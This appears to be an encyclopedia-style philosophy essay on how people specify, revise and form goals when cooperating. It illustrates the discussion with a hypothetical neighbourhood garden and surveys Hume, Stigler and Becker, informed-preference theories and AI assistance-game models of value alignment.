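# Cooperation when goals are not fixed: how people form, revise and specify their goals with others

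## What it means for a goal not to be fixed

People cooperate when they work with each other and not merely side by side. In most theories of cooperation from economics, philosophy and computer science, each person arrives with goals, and the problem is how to serve those goals together or reconcile them where they clash. This is often a fair description. Two strangers carrying a pram up a flight of stairs, for example, know what they are trying to do. But people also start joint projects with goals that are too vague to act on, or that they will abandon once they hear what someone else needs, and they can end up wanting things they did not want at the start. How to understand cooperation in such cases is a question for ethics and for the philosophy of practical reason, which studies how people work out what to do.

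In a hypothetical case, two neighbours, Mara and Tom, take over a vacant plot on their street. Mara wants "something green" there but hasn't thought much about what. Tom wants parking spaces. A soil test shows contamination, so they can't grow food in the ground, and Mara settles on raised vegetable beds filled with clean soil. Tom then learns that a disabled neighbour has no outdoor space she can reach, and he drops the parking plan. They build the beds, with paths the neighbour can use. After a year, both care about the garden for its own sake and would keep tending it even if the neighbour moved away and the shop sold better vegetables.

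### Goals, preferences and values

A goal, or end, is what a person acts for. Tom's goal is to have parking spaces, so he paces out the plot and gets a quote for asphalt. The spaces are also a means, because he wants them so that he can stop circling the block at night. A final end is a goal that a person pursues for its own sake, whatever else it may bring. Something can start as a means and become a final end, as the garden does.

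The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". They are subjective because they belong to a person or group, and comparative because they rank one item against another, whereas calling something "good" does not. A preference is less than a goal, because Tom may prefer a playground to a lawn and do nothing to get either. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) argues that preferences in economics are, and ought to be, total as well. A total ranking takes into account everything the person thinks relevant, in Tom's case both his convenience and his conscience.

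A value is something a person cares about and treats as a reason for goals and preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a thin concept because a ranking shows which option a person prefers but not why. They argue that people construct these rankings from their reasons and values. Someone who knew only that Tom ranked parking above a garden could not have foreseen his change of mind, but someone who knew that he cared about his neighbours might have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also find that AI researchers tend to group goals, preferences, intentions and values under the word "reward". (In that field, a reward function is a formal rule that scores actions or outcomes by how well they satisfy someone's preferences.) Grouping them makes change awkward to describe, because Tom's goal changed while the value behind it stayed the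 same.

### Specification, revision and formation

A goal is fixed when a person has it before an interaction begins and keeps it unchanged throughout, and the other party does nothing to alter it. Goals can fail to be fixed in different ways, and the plot has an example of each.

Mara specifies her goal: she makes a vague goal more precise without abandoning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* points out that many basic aims in life are rather inchoate. People want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without a clear idea of what either requires of them, and until they specify such ends they cannot begin to choose means or to rank outcomes. Mara is in this position before the soil test. She cannot order materials for "something green", and if Tom asked her whether a hedge would be better than a lawn she would have little to go on. The contamination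 forces the matter, because she now has to ask what she wanted the green for. Her original goal survives in the answer, since anyone who has the vegetable beds has something green. (The philosopher Henry Richardson has given this relation between a vague end and its specification a stricter definition.)

Choosing vegetable beds seems to change Mara's goal, not just give her a means to "something green". A person looks for means once she can tell success from failure, and Mara couldn't yet do that. Ivy on a fence would have fit her words but might have disappointed her. By choosing vegetables, she decides what will count as success, and the timber and screws are means to that. Some choices, such as how high to build the beds, could count as either part of the goal or a means to it.

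It is harder to say whether Mara wanted vegetables all along. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preference ranking. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, typically because the person has a complete ranking that she has not yet discovered by reflection or observation. Others have several possible resolutions, and how she will fill them is undetermined. Still others have none. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. An observer could not tell whether Mara's gap was of the first or second kind. If it had one resolution, her goal was fixed and she did not yet know it. If it had several, she made up her mind, and a different soil report or conversation could have led her to another choice without anyone making a mistake.

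Tom's change is a revision, which means giving up a goal or replacing it, for instance after experience or on learning of another person's need. It differs from Mara's case because a garden is not a more precise version of a car park. The usual principle that people should take the necessary means to their ends does not explain what Tom did. According to the entry on practical reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers read this principle as a demand for consistency only. Someone who intends an end, and believes that it requires a certain step, can satisfy the demand by intending the step or by dropping the end. Tom's parking would require him to leave his neighbour without a place to sit outside. He would be consistent whether he went ahead on those terms or gave up the spaces, so something else must have moved him to give them up, presumably his concern for her.

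Goal formation is acquiring a goal one did not have before. Mara first worked on the garden for vegetables, and Tom for the neighbour's access. After a year, they pursue it for its own sake. They still have their earlier goals, so the new goal has not replaced them, and neither began with a vague wish for such a garden that became more precise over the year. The natural test is whether they would still turn up to weed if their earlier purposes were gone.

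Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, make similar distinctions for people who work with AI systems. They call whatever settles what counts as success a "target", and say that interaction can reveal, refine or constitute it. A user might ask an image generator for a modern coffee shop, see several, and realize that she wants a quiet neighbourhood café. She has then changed the standard by which she judges the pictures. Refinement is close to specification. A revealed target already existed and only had to be put into words, so it may have been fixed in the sense above. Constitution covers both replacing a standard and forming a new one, which raise different problems. When Tom abandons parking, one can ask whether he was right to give up that goal. His coming to love the garden raises the puzzle of how he could have had a reason to pursue something he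 did not yet care about. Fourati and colleagues also warn that in any of these cases a target can become more definite without becoming more desirable, so Mara might have specified her goal badly.

### Two meanings of cooperation

Cooperation covers two activities that are easy to confuse. People cooperate when they act together on goals each already has, as Mara and Tom do on the Saturday they shovel soil into the finished beds. They also cooperate when they help each other decide what to aim for. Tom does this when he asks Mara what she wants the green for, and Mara would do it by taking Tom to meet the neighbour. The two activities have different standards of success. Shovelling goes well if the beds get filled. A conversation about goals can go well before any work begins, and it can go badly even if the later work is excellent, as when two people build a handsome lawn that neither turns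 out to want.

Most real projects mix the two. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, an intention of two or more people to do something together, helps explain how. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, two people each intend that they paint the house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. On Bratman's account, they share an intention only if each also intends that their more detailed plans fit together. They can therefore have a joint aim before they settle the colour, and that aim gives them a framework for bargaining over it. They also don't need to agree on why they are painting. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. Similarly, Mara and Tom can act together in a full sense when she builds the beds for the harvest and he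 builds them for the neighbour, whether or not either has helped the other decide what to aim at.

### What a bargaining model needs before it can start

The difference between the two meanings shows up clearly in bargaining theory. The standard model goes back to 1950, when Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, idealized the situation as one between two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill. Each can accurately compare his desires for various things, and each has full knowledge of the other's tastes and preferences. A theorist who applies the model to the plot lists the possible agreements, gives each person a payoff for every one of them, and adds the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. The rule that carries Nash's name then selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over disagreement:

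(Mara's payoff − Mara's disagreement payoff) × (Tom's payoff − Tom's disagreement payoff)

Suppose that disagreement leaves the plot as waste ground, worth 0 to both, and that they consider only three agreements. (Nash's full model also allows lotteries between agreements, omitted here to keep the arithmetic short.) Tom's payoffs before he hears about the neighbour are easy to write down, but Mara's depend on what "something green" means. Half the plot is nearly as good as all of it if she wants a pleasant view, but almost useless if she wants a harvest worth the trouble.

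| Agreement | Tom | Mara, if she wants a view | Mara, if she wants a harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parking | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Half parking, half green | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| All green | 2 | 10 | 10 |

If Mara specifies her goal as the view, the products are 10, 63 and 20, and the rule selects the split. If she specifies it as the harvest, the products are 10, 14 and 20, and the rule selects an all-green plot. Tom's desires are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from Mara's specification. Before the soil test she has not made one, so she has no column in the table and the theorist cannot calculate the products.

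Suppose Tom now learns about the neighbour, and his payoffs become 2 for parking, 5 for the split and 9 for the garden. The garden then wins easily, whichever column of payoffs is Mara's. The model can represent the new numbers but not how Tom got from the old ones to the new ones, which is the main reason the outcome changes. If he and Mara had struck a bargain a month earlier, assuming that she wanted a view, half the plot would now be under asphalt. The neighbour is not a party to the bargain, so her need enters the model only if it changes Tom's payoffs.

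A defender of the model can treat open payoffs as unknown payoffs if there is already a fact about which column is Mara's. The defender can then assign a probability to each column and let Tom bargain under uncertainty. Assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose reward function it does not know at the start, deal with this kind of ignorance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave these games their standard form. If there is no fact yet about which column is Mara's, the probabilities describe what she will decide after talking to Tom. Their conversation then helps produce the payoffs, and can hardly count as a way of measuring something that was already there.

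Value alignment research aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, preferences or values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as static, and as independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. They grant that this is reasonable for short interactions, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that a person's higher-level goals can change significantly over months of use, which undermines methods of training and evaluation that assume fixed preferences. One response, proposed in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), is for an AI system to keep an explicit record of a person's goals and revisit it during the work, since new information can change how much a goal matters or expose a conflict between goals.

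### Five views and three questions

Philosophers and AI researchers have defended at least five views of what cooperation is when goals are open, and the story of Mara and Tom's plot can be explained differently on each. The most familiar view is that cooperation serves goals people already have, so Mara and Tom were finding out what they wanted and how to get it. Another is that people settle vague goals by making them more specific, so the most important step was Mara's move from "green" to vegetable beds. Some philosophers hold that people can acquire values they do not yet hold, and they would focus on the year in which two people with other purposes came to care about a garden. Others hold that people form goals together, so the garden became the pair's goal through what they did and said to each other, and neither had started with it. A fifth view is that cooperation needs agreed terms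 rather than settled goals, so Mara and Tom could have shared the plot on fair conditions while each remained undecided about what it was for.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether goals really change, or whether people only change their beliefs about how to reach them. Tom may have had one deep goal throughout, to live conveniently and be decent to his neighbours, and only learned that parking did not serve it. The second is which goals count when earlier and later ones conflict. A friend who had promised in March to help Tom get his parking spaces would need to know whether the promise still binds her in June. The third is when it is acceptable to influence another person's goals. What Mara told Tom about the neighbour was true, but she may have told him because he ought to know, or because she wanted the whole plot for vegetables and had noticed that he was soft-hearted.

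## The view that cooperation serves goals people already have

If cooperation serves goals people already have, a good collaborator learns what the other person wants and then helps them achieve it. On this view, nothing fundamental changed on Mara and Tom's plot, because each only helped the other act on concerns they both already had. Philosophers and economists defended the view long before AI researchers gave it a mathematical form, which makes its assumptions easy to see.

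### What reasoning can change

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. People use reasoning to learn what is true, and in particular what causes what. Mara can learn from a soil test that vegetables grown in the ground would be unsafe to eat, but the result matters to her only because she already wants not to be poisoned. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions.

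Hume still left reason a good deal of indirect influence over desire. A person may want something because of a false belief about it, or may choose means that will not work, and the desire goes away once she sees the mistake. In Hume's example, someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and stops when a friend convinces him that it doesn't. He still wants something that tastes good, which was his goal all along, though an onlooker might think he had given up a goal. Tom fits the same pattern if he wanted parking on the assumption that it would deprive nobody.

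Hume returned to the subject in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Such a chain of reasons must end in something a person wants for its own sake, and reasoning does not supply that want. So a helper can correct beliefs and point out better means, but once the errors are gone there is nothing left to argue about, and the helper can only serve the goals that remain.

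This argument is not enough to establish the view, because final ends could change all the time for other reasons even if reasoning does not produce them. Hume himself thought that habit and sympathy shape what people care about, and either could have made Tom a gardener.

### Stable tastes and the love of music

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), where they proposed to explain behaviour on the assumption that tastes do not change over time or differ in important ways between people. Music looks like a counterexample, because people who listen to good music tend to want more of it, as if listening had given them a new taste.

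Stigler and Becker's answer was to redescribe what the listener wants. She does not want hours of listening as such. She uses the hours to produce something they called music appreciation, and how much of it an hour yields depends on her accumulated skill and experience:

utility = U(M, Z), with M = M(t, S)

Here M is music appreciation, Z is everything else she enjoys, t is the time she gives to music, and S is her stock of "music capital", which grows with past listening and with education. As S rises, each unit of appreciation takes her less time, so she consumes more of it, for the same reason that people buy more of a good when its price falls. Her tastes, represented by the function U, do not change.

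The model fits Tom's year in the garden quite well. Suppose an hour there gives him one unit of enjoyment in the first spring and four units once he knows the plants, so the time needed for each unit falls from sixty minutes to fifteen. If his demand for this enjoyment has a constant elasticity of 1.5 with respect to that time, he goes from one unit a week to eight, and from one hour to two. With an elasticity of 0.5, he would go from one unit to two and spend only half an hour. (The calculation leaves out that gardening now also makes later gardening more rewarding.) Stigler and Becker treated heroin as the reverse case: use reduces the capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria requires more of the drug, and a user whose demand is inelastic takes more heroin even though he gets less euphoria.

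Their main reason for the assumption was methodological. An economist who can posit a new taste whenever behaviour changes can explain anything, whereas one who holds tastes constant has to look for a change in prices, incomes or knowledge, and may find one. That is a good research policy, and they did not claim to have proved the assumption. But the stability comes partly from how the theorist defines the objects of taste. Nobody observes "music appreciation" directly, and a theorist can usually find some commodity abstract enough that the taste for it has not changed. If Tom's goal is described this way, as a desire only for enjoyment, a friend could help him just as well by replacing the garden with a more enjoyable hobby. Tom would probably disagree, because he would tend these particular beds even if they became a bit of a chore.

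### The moral case for leaving goals alone

There is a moral reason to take people's goals as they are, whatever the psychology turns out to be. If Mara decides that parking is a shallow thing to want and tries to give Tom a better goal, she replaces his judgement about his own life with hers. John Stuart Mill objected in *On Liberty* (1859) that outsiders know far less about a person's circumstances and feelings than the person does, and care less about how things turn out for him. John Harsanyi's *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) defends a related principle, preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good for them. A helper who is allowed to improve other people's goals may also change them to suit herself, as Mara might by steering Tom towards the vegetables she wants.

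This is probably the best reason to hold the view, but it supports a narrower claim than that goals are fixed. Tom's goal in June is as much his own as his goal in March was, so respecting his preferences means following them when they change. The principle also gives little guidance to someone whose own conduct will affect what Tom wants. Mara would influence his goals even by keeping quiet about the neighbour, because her silence would make him more likely to stick with the parking plan.

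### One goal, drawn once

Assistance games turn the idea of serving an existing goal into mathematics. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, there are two players, a human and a robot. Before either moves, chance settles the initial state of the world and a parameter θ (theta), which encodes what the human wants. The human observes θ and the robot does not, though both know the probabilities from which it came. At each step they see the state, choose their actions, and receive the same reward, R, which depends on the state, on both actions and on θ. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected value of

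Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)

where s_t is the state at step t, the two a's are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. Because the reward is common to both, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it, and nobody has to program teaching or learning in as a separate aim. The robot does not take over the human's tastes, either. If she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to get her coffee, not to want coffee.

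A small example from the same work shows how a person can convey her preferences through her choices. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot can then make ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes she is choosing as she would alone will respond to two paperclips by making ninety more, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each, it makes fifty of each, and the total is 51. So she gives up 0.04 at the start to show the robot that she is nearly indifferent.

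Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, studied this kind of signalling in a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot at first expects salad. She waits at a point where someone making salad would add spinach, and a robot that assumes she is deliberately signalling can work out that she wants soup. With four possible recipes and a human who chose well but not perfectly, teams cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time when the robot made this assumption, and 46 per cent when it interpreted her actions as if she were working alone.

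In all these exchanges, the information flows one way, from a goal that is already there to a helper that lacks it. The definition of the game guarantees this by making the goal fixed, which takes three assumptions:

- The goal exists beforehand. Chance fixes θ before the first move, and the human knows it.
- The goal does not change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameters "static", and the same θ scores every step.
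- The helper does not alter the goal. The game has a rule for how the players' actions change the world, but none by which they could change θ.

The assumption that the goal does not change also affects how the robot interprets evidence. Suppose that by the end of spring, Tom's behaviour has led a robot to odds of 99 to 1 that he wants parking rather than a garden. In June he changes his mind and starts doing things that are four times as likely from someone who wants a garden. The odds on parking fall to about 25 to 1 after one such action, 6 to 1 after two and 3 to 2 after three, so the robot favours the garden only after the fourth. A robot with a static θ gives Tom's conduct in March the same weight as his conduct in June, because its model attributes both to the same goal. The more evidence it has gathered for his old goal, the longer it will take to detect the change.

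### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made assistance games much larger and easier to solve, but have mostly kept the assumptions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10^400; earlier studies had used fewer than twenty. At the start of each episode, the program picks a house from a dataset and shows the house only to the human. The human and the assistant gain or lose a point for every block either of them places or removes, depending on whether the change brings the structure closer to that house.

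The assistant works well on these terms. In simulation, it built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants, who each built the same house alone and with different assistants, rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

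Outside the experiment, someone who breaks a block may be correcting a mistake, or she may have seen the wall and decided she wants a lower one. The second possibility could not arise in the recorded building sessions on which the simulated human was based, because the game showed builders the target house as a transparent blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal for extending the method to chatbots also fixes the goal in advance. One language model would play a user with a written task, the assistant would help, and another model would judge whether the pair had completed the task as described. If the simulated user talked the problem over and sensibly decided to do something else, that would reduce the score.

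Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also start from a goal that the human knows and the robot must infer. In their example, the pair are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the human wants, and one of two equally good moves for the other shape. Suppose the robot assumes she is working alone and starts with probability b on the right shape. Seeing the side placement raises this probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). If it starts at one quarter, it reaches only 0.4, so the robot finishes the wrong shape and she cannot prevent it. A robot that expects her to choose informative moves can resolve the doubt at once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot corrigible because she can steer it to either shape, whatever it expected at first. This protects a person whose helper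 has misjudged what she wants, but not a person who is still deciding.

Adding conversation does not by itself remove the assumption that people's goals are set in advance. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant asks clarifying questions and either party can end the exchange, but the user's intent is still drawn from a prior at the start. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the game as a signalling game, in which chance has already picked the person's hidden type, which consists of a utility function and some random noise.

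In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax one assumption by letting the human's preference change between rounds. They prove that, over many rounds, the human and the assistant can learn to work together with a guaranteed level of success, provided that the whole sequence of preferences is settled before play begins, so the preferences can't change in response to anything the assistant does.

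They also show why they need the restriction. Suppose that in each round of a game the human wants one of three things but has only two signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant delivers the right thing. A fixed code for the two things that turn out to be wanted most often would succeed in at least two thirds of the rounds. An adversary who chooses each new preference after watching earlier rounds can hold the pair to an expected success rate of at most one half, so the pair falls short of the fixed code by at least one sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play. This is a worst case, and Tom is not trying to be misunderstood, but the guarantee does not cover a person whose goals respond to her helper.

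| Work | Goal exists beforehand | Goal does not change | Helper does not alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| *Rational Clarification* | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Assumed, round by round | Relaxed | Assumed |

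Some work in robotics lets the helper influence the goal. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), a robot's planning takes into account that it can change which goal a person wants to reach. The paper notes, however, that one could also describe the person as having a static reward and changing subgoals, as Stigler and Becker would have. Not everyone in value alignment thinks in terms of fixed objectives either. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and suggested that the view of alignment as coordinating objective functions probably stems from the original work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They instead define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, and point out that the machines' actions may shape human values as well as realize them.

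### What people would want if they knew more

Defenders of the view that goals are given can accept that people don't always know what they want. In a refined version of the view, a helper should serve informed preferences, meaning what a person would prefer with better information and clearer reasoning. A person who seems to change her goal is then discovering one she had all along. Harsanyi had already argued that the preferences that deserve respect are a person's "true" ones, which she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose.

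Richard Brandt developed a version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly recalls the relevant available information at the right moments. She gets facts and logic but no advice about what is worth wanting. Brandt thought this would weaken desires that rest on false beliefs, on generalizing from an untypical case, or on early deprivation. If Tom wants a private parking space mainly because thieves once stole his family's car on a street nothing like this one, the procedure might weaken his desire.

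Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), changed the question from what an informed person would want for herself to what she would want her uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest in that condition. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton's change matters because an informed self no longer needs some things that an uninformed one does, such as information. The informed self also becomes an adviser, whose advice depends on what Lonnie is like and what situation he is in.

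The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and only where these extrapolated wishes converge. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who gives him box A does what the man asked but doesn't get him what he wanted. Hume would agree up to this point, but Yudkowsky also included what people would wish if they had "grown up farther together", which goes beyond supplying facts. People who grow up together affect what each other cares about, so the extrapolation seems to include some of the ways people form goals together, which the view that cooperation serves existing goals leaves out.

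*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models the refined view formally. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser must learn by trying them. In the assistive version, the person doesn't know her own reward function at first. She suggests an option, the robot carries out that option or another, and she experiences the result, which the robot cannot see. The paper's example is a person rearranging her desk to find out what suits her, with a robot that may propose a layout she would never have tried.

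A robot can make lasting mistakes if it assumes that a person still learning what she wants already knows. Chan and colleagues prove that if she repeats whatever has seemed best so far, and the robot copies her most frequent choice, the two can settle on an inferior option for good. Robots that allow for her learning tend to try options on her behalf, watch what she picks, and then act on it. The pair can do well even if she chooses poorly by herself. Suppose payoffs are either good or bad, and she stays with an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. On her own, she would keep choosing worse options a fixed share of the time. But the robot can infer from her choices exactly what results she got, so the pair can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the payoffs directly.

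This allows for a human who does not know her goal, but it still assumes that she has one. The parameters that determine her payoffs are drawn once at the start, so trying one desk layout does not change how much she will like another.

The refined view also loses some of the moral argument that made the simple view attractive. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that anyone who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore their actual wishes, and even bully them. Chan and colleagues' robot overrides the person's choice in order to explore for her, which is harmless with desks but would be high-handed with a career. A defender of the refined view can reply that a helper may treat a person's informed preferences as a reason to give her information, and still leave the decision to her. For example, Lonnie's friend can tell him about dehydration and still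 let him choose the milk.

### What full information would have to include

J. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), objected that the same facts move people differently depending on how someone presents them. Tom might read one sentence about the neighbour, see a photograph of her windowless kitchen, or spend an afternoon there. He might also imagine circling the block at midnight with a sleeping child in the car. Any of these could provide the vivid information Brandt's procedure calls for, but they might leave Tom with different desires. Choosing the right presentation requires judging which considerations ought to move him, and Brandt had hoped to avoid such judgements. A defender can fall back on the desires that would survive every reasonable presentation, though there may be fewer of those than Brandt's theory implied.

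David Sobel objects in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that an adviser could compare two very different lives fairly only if she knew what each is like from the inside. Reading a report would not teach her this, so she would somehow have to live both lives. If she lives them one after another, the earlier life affects how she experiences the later one. Sobel gives the example of a traditional Amish life, which feels as it does partly because the person living it has not known the alternatives. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, it is unclear why that jumble of memories would lead her to one stable ranking, or why it would be the ranking of the person she is advising.

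This difficulty does not arise in the assistive bandit, where payoffs are assumed not to depend on what the person has tried before. That assumption is a fair approximation for choosing a desk layout or finding out whether one likes a fruit, but a poor one for becoming a parent or emigrating.

Connie Rosati made a related point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person appreciates a life through particular traits and concerns. A quiet life looks different to a restless person than to a calm one, and no one can be both at once. An adviser who could appreciate every life equally might have no recognizable character, or at least not the character of the person she advises. Even if she could exist, that person might reasonably ask why a stranger's wishes should settle what is good for him.

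Defenders can answer much of this criticism. Railton's version needs an adviser who understands a particular person's constitution and circumstances, not one who has lived every life. Most choices, including Lonnie's, don't require a ranking of whole lives. A theorist can also accept that informed preferences give only a partial ranking, and that where different ways of being informed would lead to different preferences, no fact settles what the person "really" wants. Sobel himself went on to defend a form of the view that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, so he did not think his arguments had refuted it. But where the ranking has gaps, a helper has no existing goal to serve, and the gaps will tend to fall in the large decisions where people most want help.

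### Changes that leave a person no better informed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution to the problem of preference change, but object that informed preferences can themselves change, whether by drift, by choice or through a transforming experience. A person may take up an art in order to come to appreciate it, adopt a new way of life, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in such cases the later preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the earlier ones.

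A variant of Tom's year illustrates their point. If the plot had become a workshop and he had spent the year restoring motorbikes with Mara, he might now love the workshop the way he in fact loves the garden. He would know more about engines and less about soil, but neither version of Tom would have discovered that the other was mistaken. Telling Tom in March that he would come to love whichever project he took up wouldn't help either, because he doesn't yet care about gardens or motorbikes.

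The defender's best reply is to look for a more general goal. Perhaps in March Tom already wanted an absorbing project to share with a neighbour, and the garden and the workshop were two ways to get one. This seems right for some people, but whether it is right in general depends partly on evidence, including experiments in which people seem to construct preferences as they choose. The reply also becomes less useful as the goal becomes more general, because a helper who knows only that Tom wants something absorbing cannot tell whether to order topsoil or a welding torch.

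Another reply is that assistance games are meant to model only bounded tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a single reward function can be adequate in narrow contexts such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people already know how they trade one consideration against another. Building the houses in Minecraft is a task of this kind. If the models are limited to such tasks, their three assumptions are ordinary simplifications, and the objections apply only when someone extends the models to an assistant that helps a person for years.

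Stuart Russell, who helped to develop assistance games, proposes that machines in general should be uncertain about the true human objective. He argues that this uncertainty makes them more controllable and more deferential. The approach's proponents list preference change among the open problems, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who cite Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of the book, includes the fact that human preferences change over time among its key points.

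In the book, Russell explains a preference with a thought experiment in which someone watches two films, each showing in full detail a future life she might lead, and says which life she would rather have. Her goals can change within a film while her preference between the films stays fixed. This fits change into the theory elegantly, but it makes the viewer very like Sobel's adviser, who has to appreciate different lives from a single standpoint.

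His case for uncertain machines may withstand this better than his account of preference does. A machine that is unsure what Tom wants has a reason to ask him before ordering the asphalt, and much the same reason if Tom is still deciding. But in an assistance game, the machine can stop asking once it has enough evidence about θ. If Tom is still making up his mind, how the machine asks may affect what he decides, and his answer in March doesn't justify skipping the question in June.

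## The view that people settle vague goals by making them more specific

On one view, people often start with a vague goal, and making it definite is a kind of reasoning that others can help with. This view competes with the view that cooperation serves goals people already have. Before the soil test, for example, Mara may have had no definite goal that a helper could learn.

### What contributes to an end

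In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about ends themselves. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end as settled and asks how to reach it. Translators have often rendered "what contributes to ends" as "means", which makes Aristotle sound as if he shared Hume's view that reason only finds ways to reach ends we already have.

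Aurel Kolnai argued in "Deliberation is of Ends" (1962) that people deliberate about their ends. He thought that someone who has one settled end and wants the most efficient way to reach it has a technical problem to solve. She deliberates in earnest when her ends compete, and they usually do, because the means to one end tend to require giving up something she cares about for other reasons. She then has to decide how much each end matters to her.

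In "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1976), David Wiggins accepted Aristotle's remark but read it differently. The Greek phrase means something like "the things towards the end", and Wiggins argued that it covers the parts of an end as well as its causes. Hiring a car can help make a good holiday possible, while swimming in the sea can be part of the holiday itself. Wiggins observed that people often start with only a vague description of what they want, such as an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession. They first have to work out what would count as one and is within their reach. If the means turn out to be too hard to find, they may have to specify the end again. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant this, but the account doesn't depend on whether he did.

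### Richardson's definition

Henry Richardson made the idea precise, for moral norms and ends alike, in "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990) and in his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). It caught on in applied ethics, where Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, describes it as a highly acclaimed way of keeping a theory's foundations connected to its conclusions about particular cases. On Richardson's definition, one end or norm specifies another if and only if it meets four conditions:

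1. The two are of the same type, for instance both ends or both duties.
2. Anything that satisfies the more specific one also satisfies the original.
3. The more specific one adds content, such as where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or for whom. Merely replacing "all" with "some" does not count.
4. Everything it adds is relevant to the original.

The condition about satisfaction applies to what Richardson (1994) calls the "absolute counterparts" of the two norms, which are the same norms read as if they had no exceptions. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of the book, he explains that this is needed because the ends and norms people start from need not be strictly universal. Someone who thinks she should keep her promises, for example, usually allows for exceptions.

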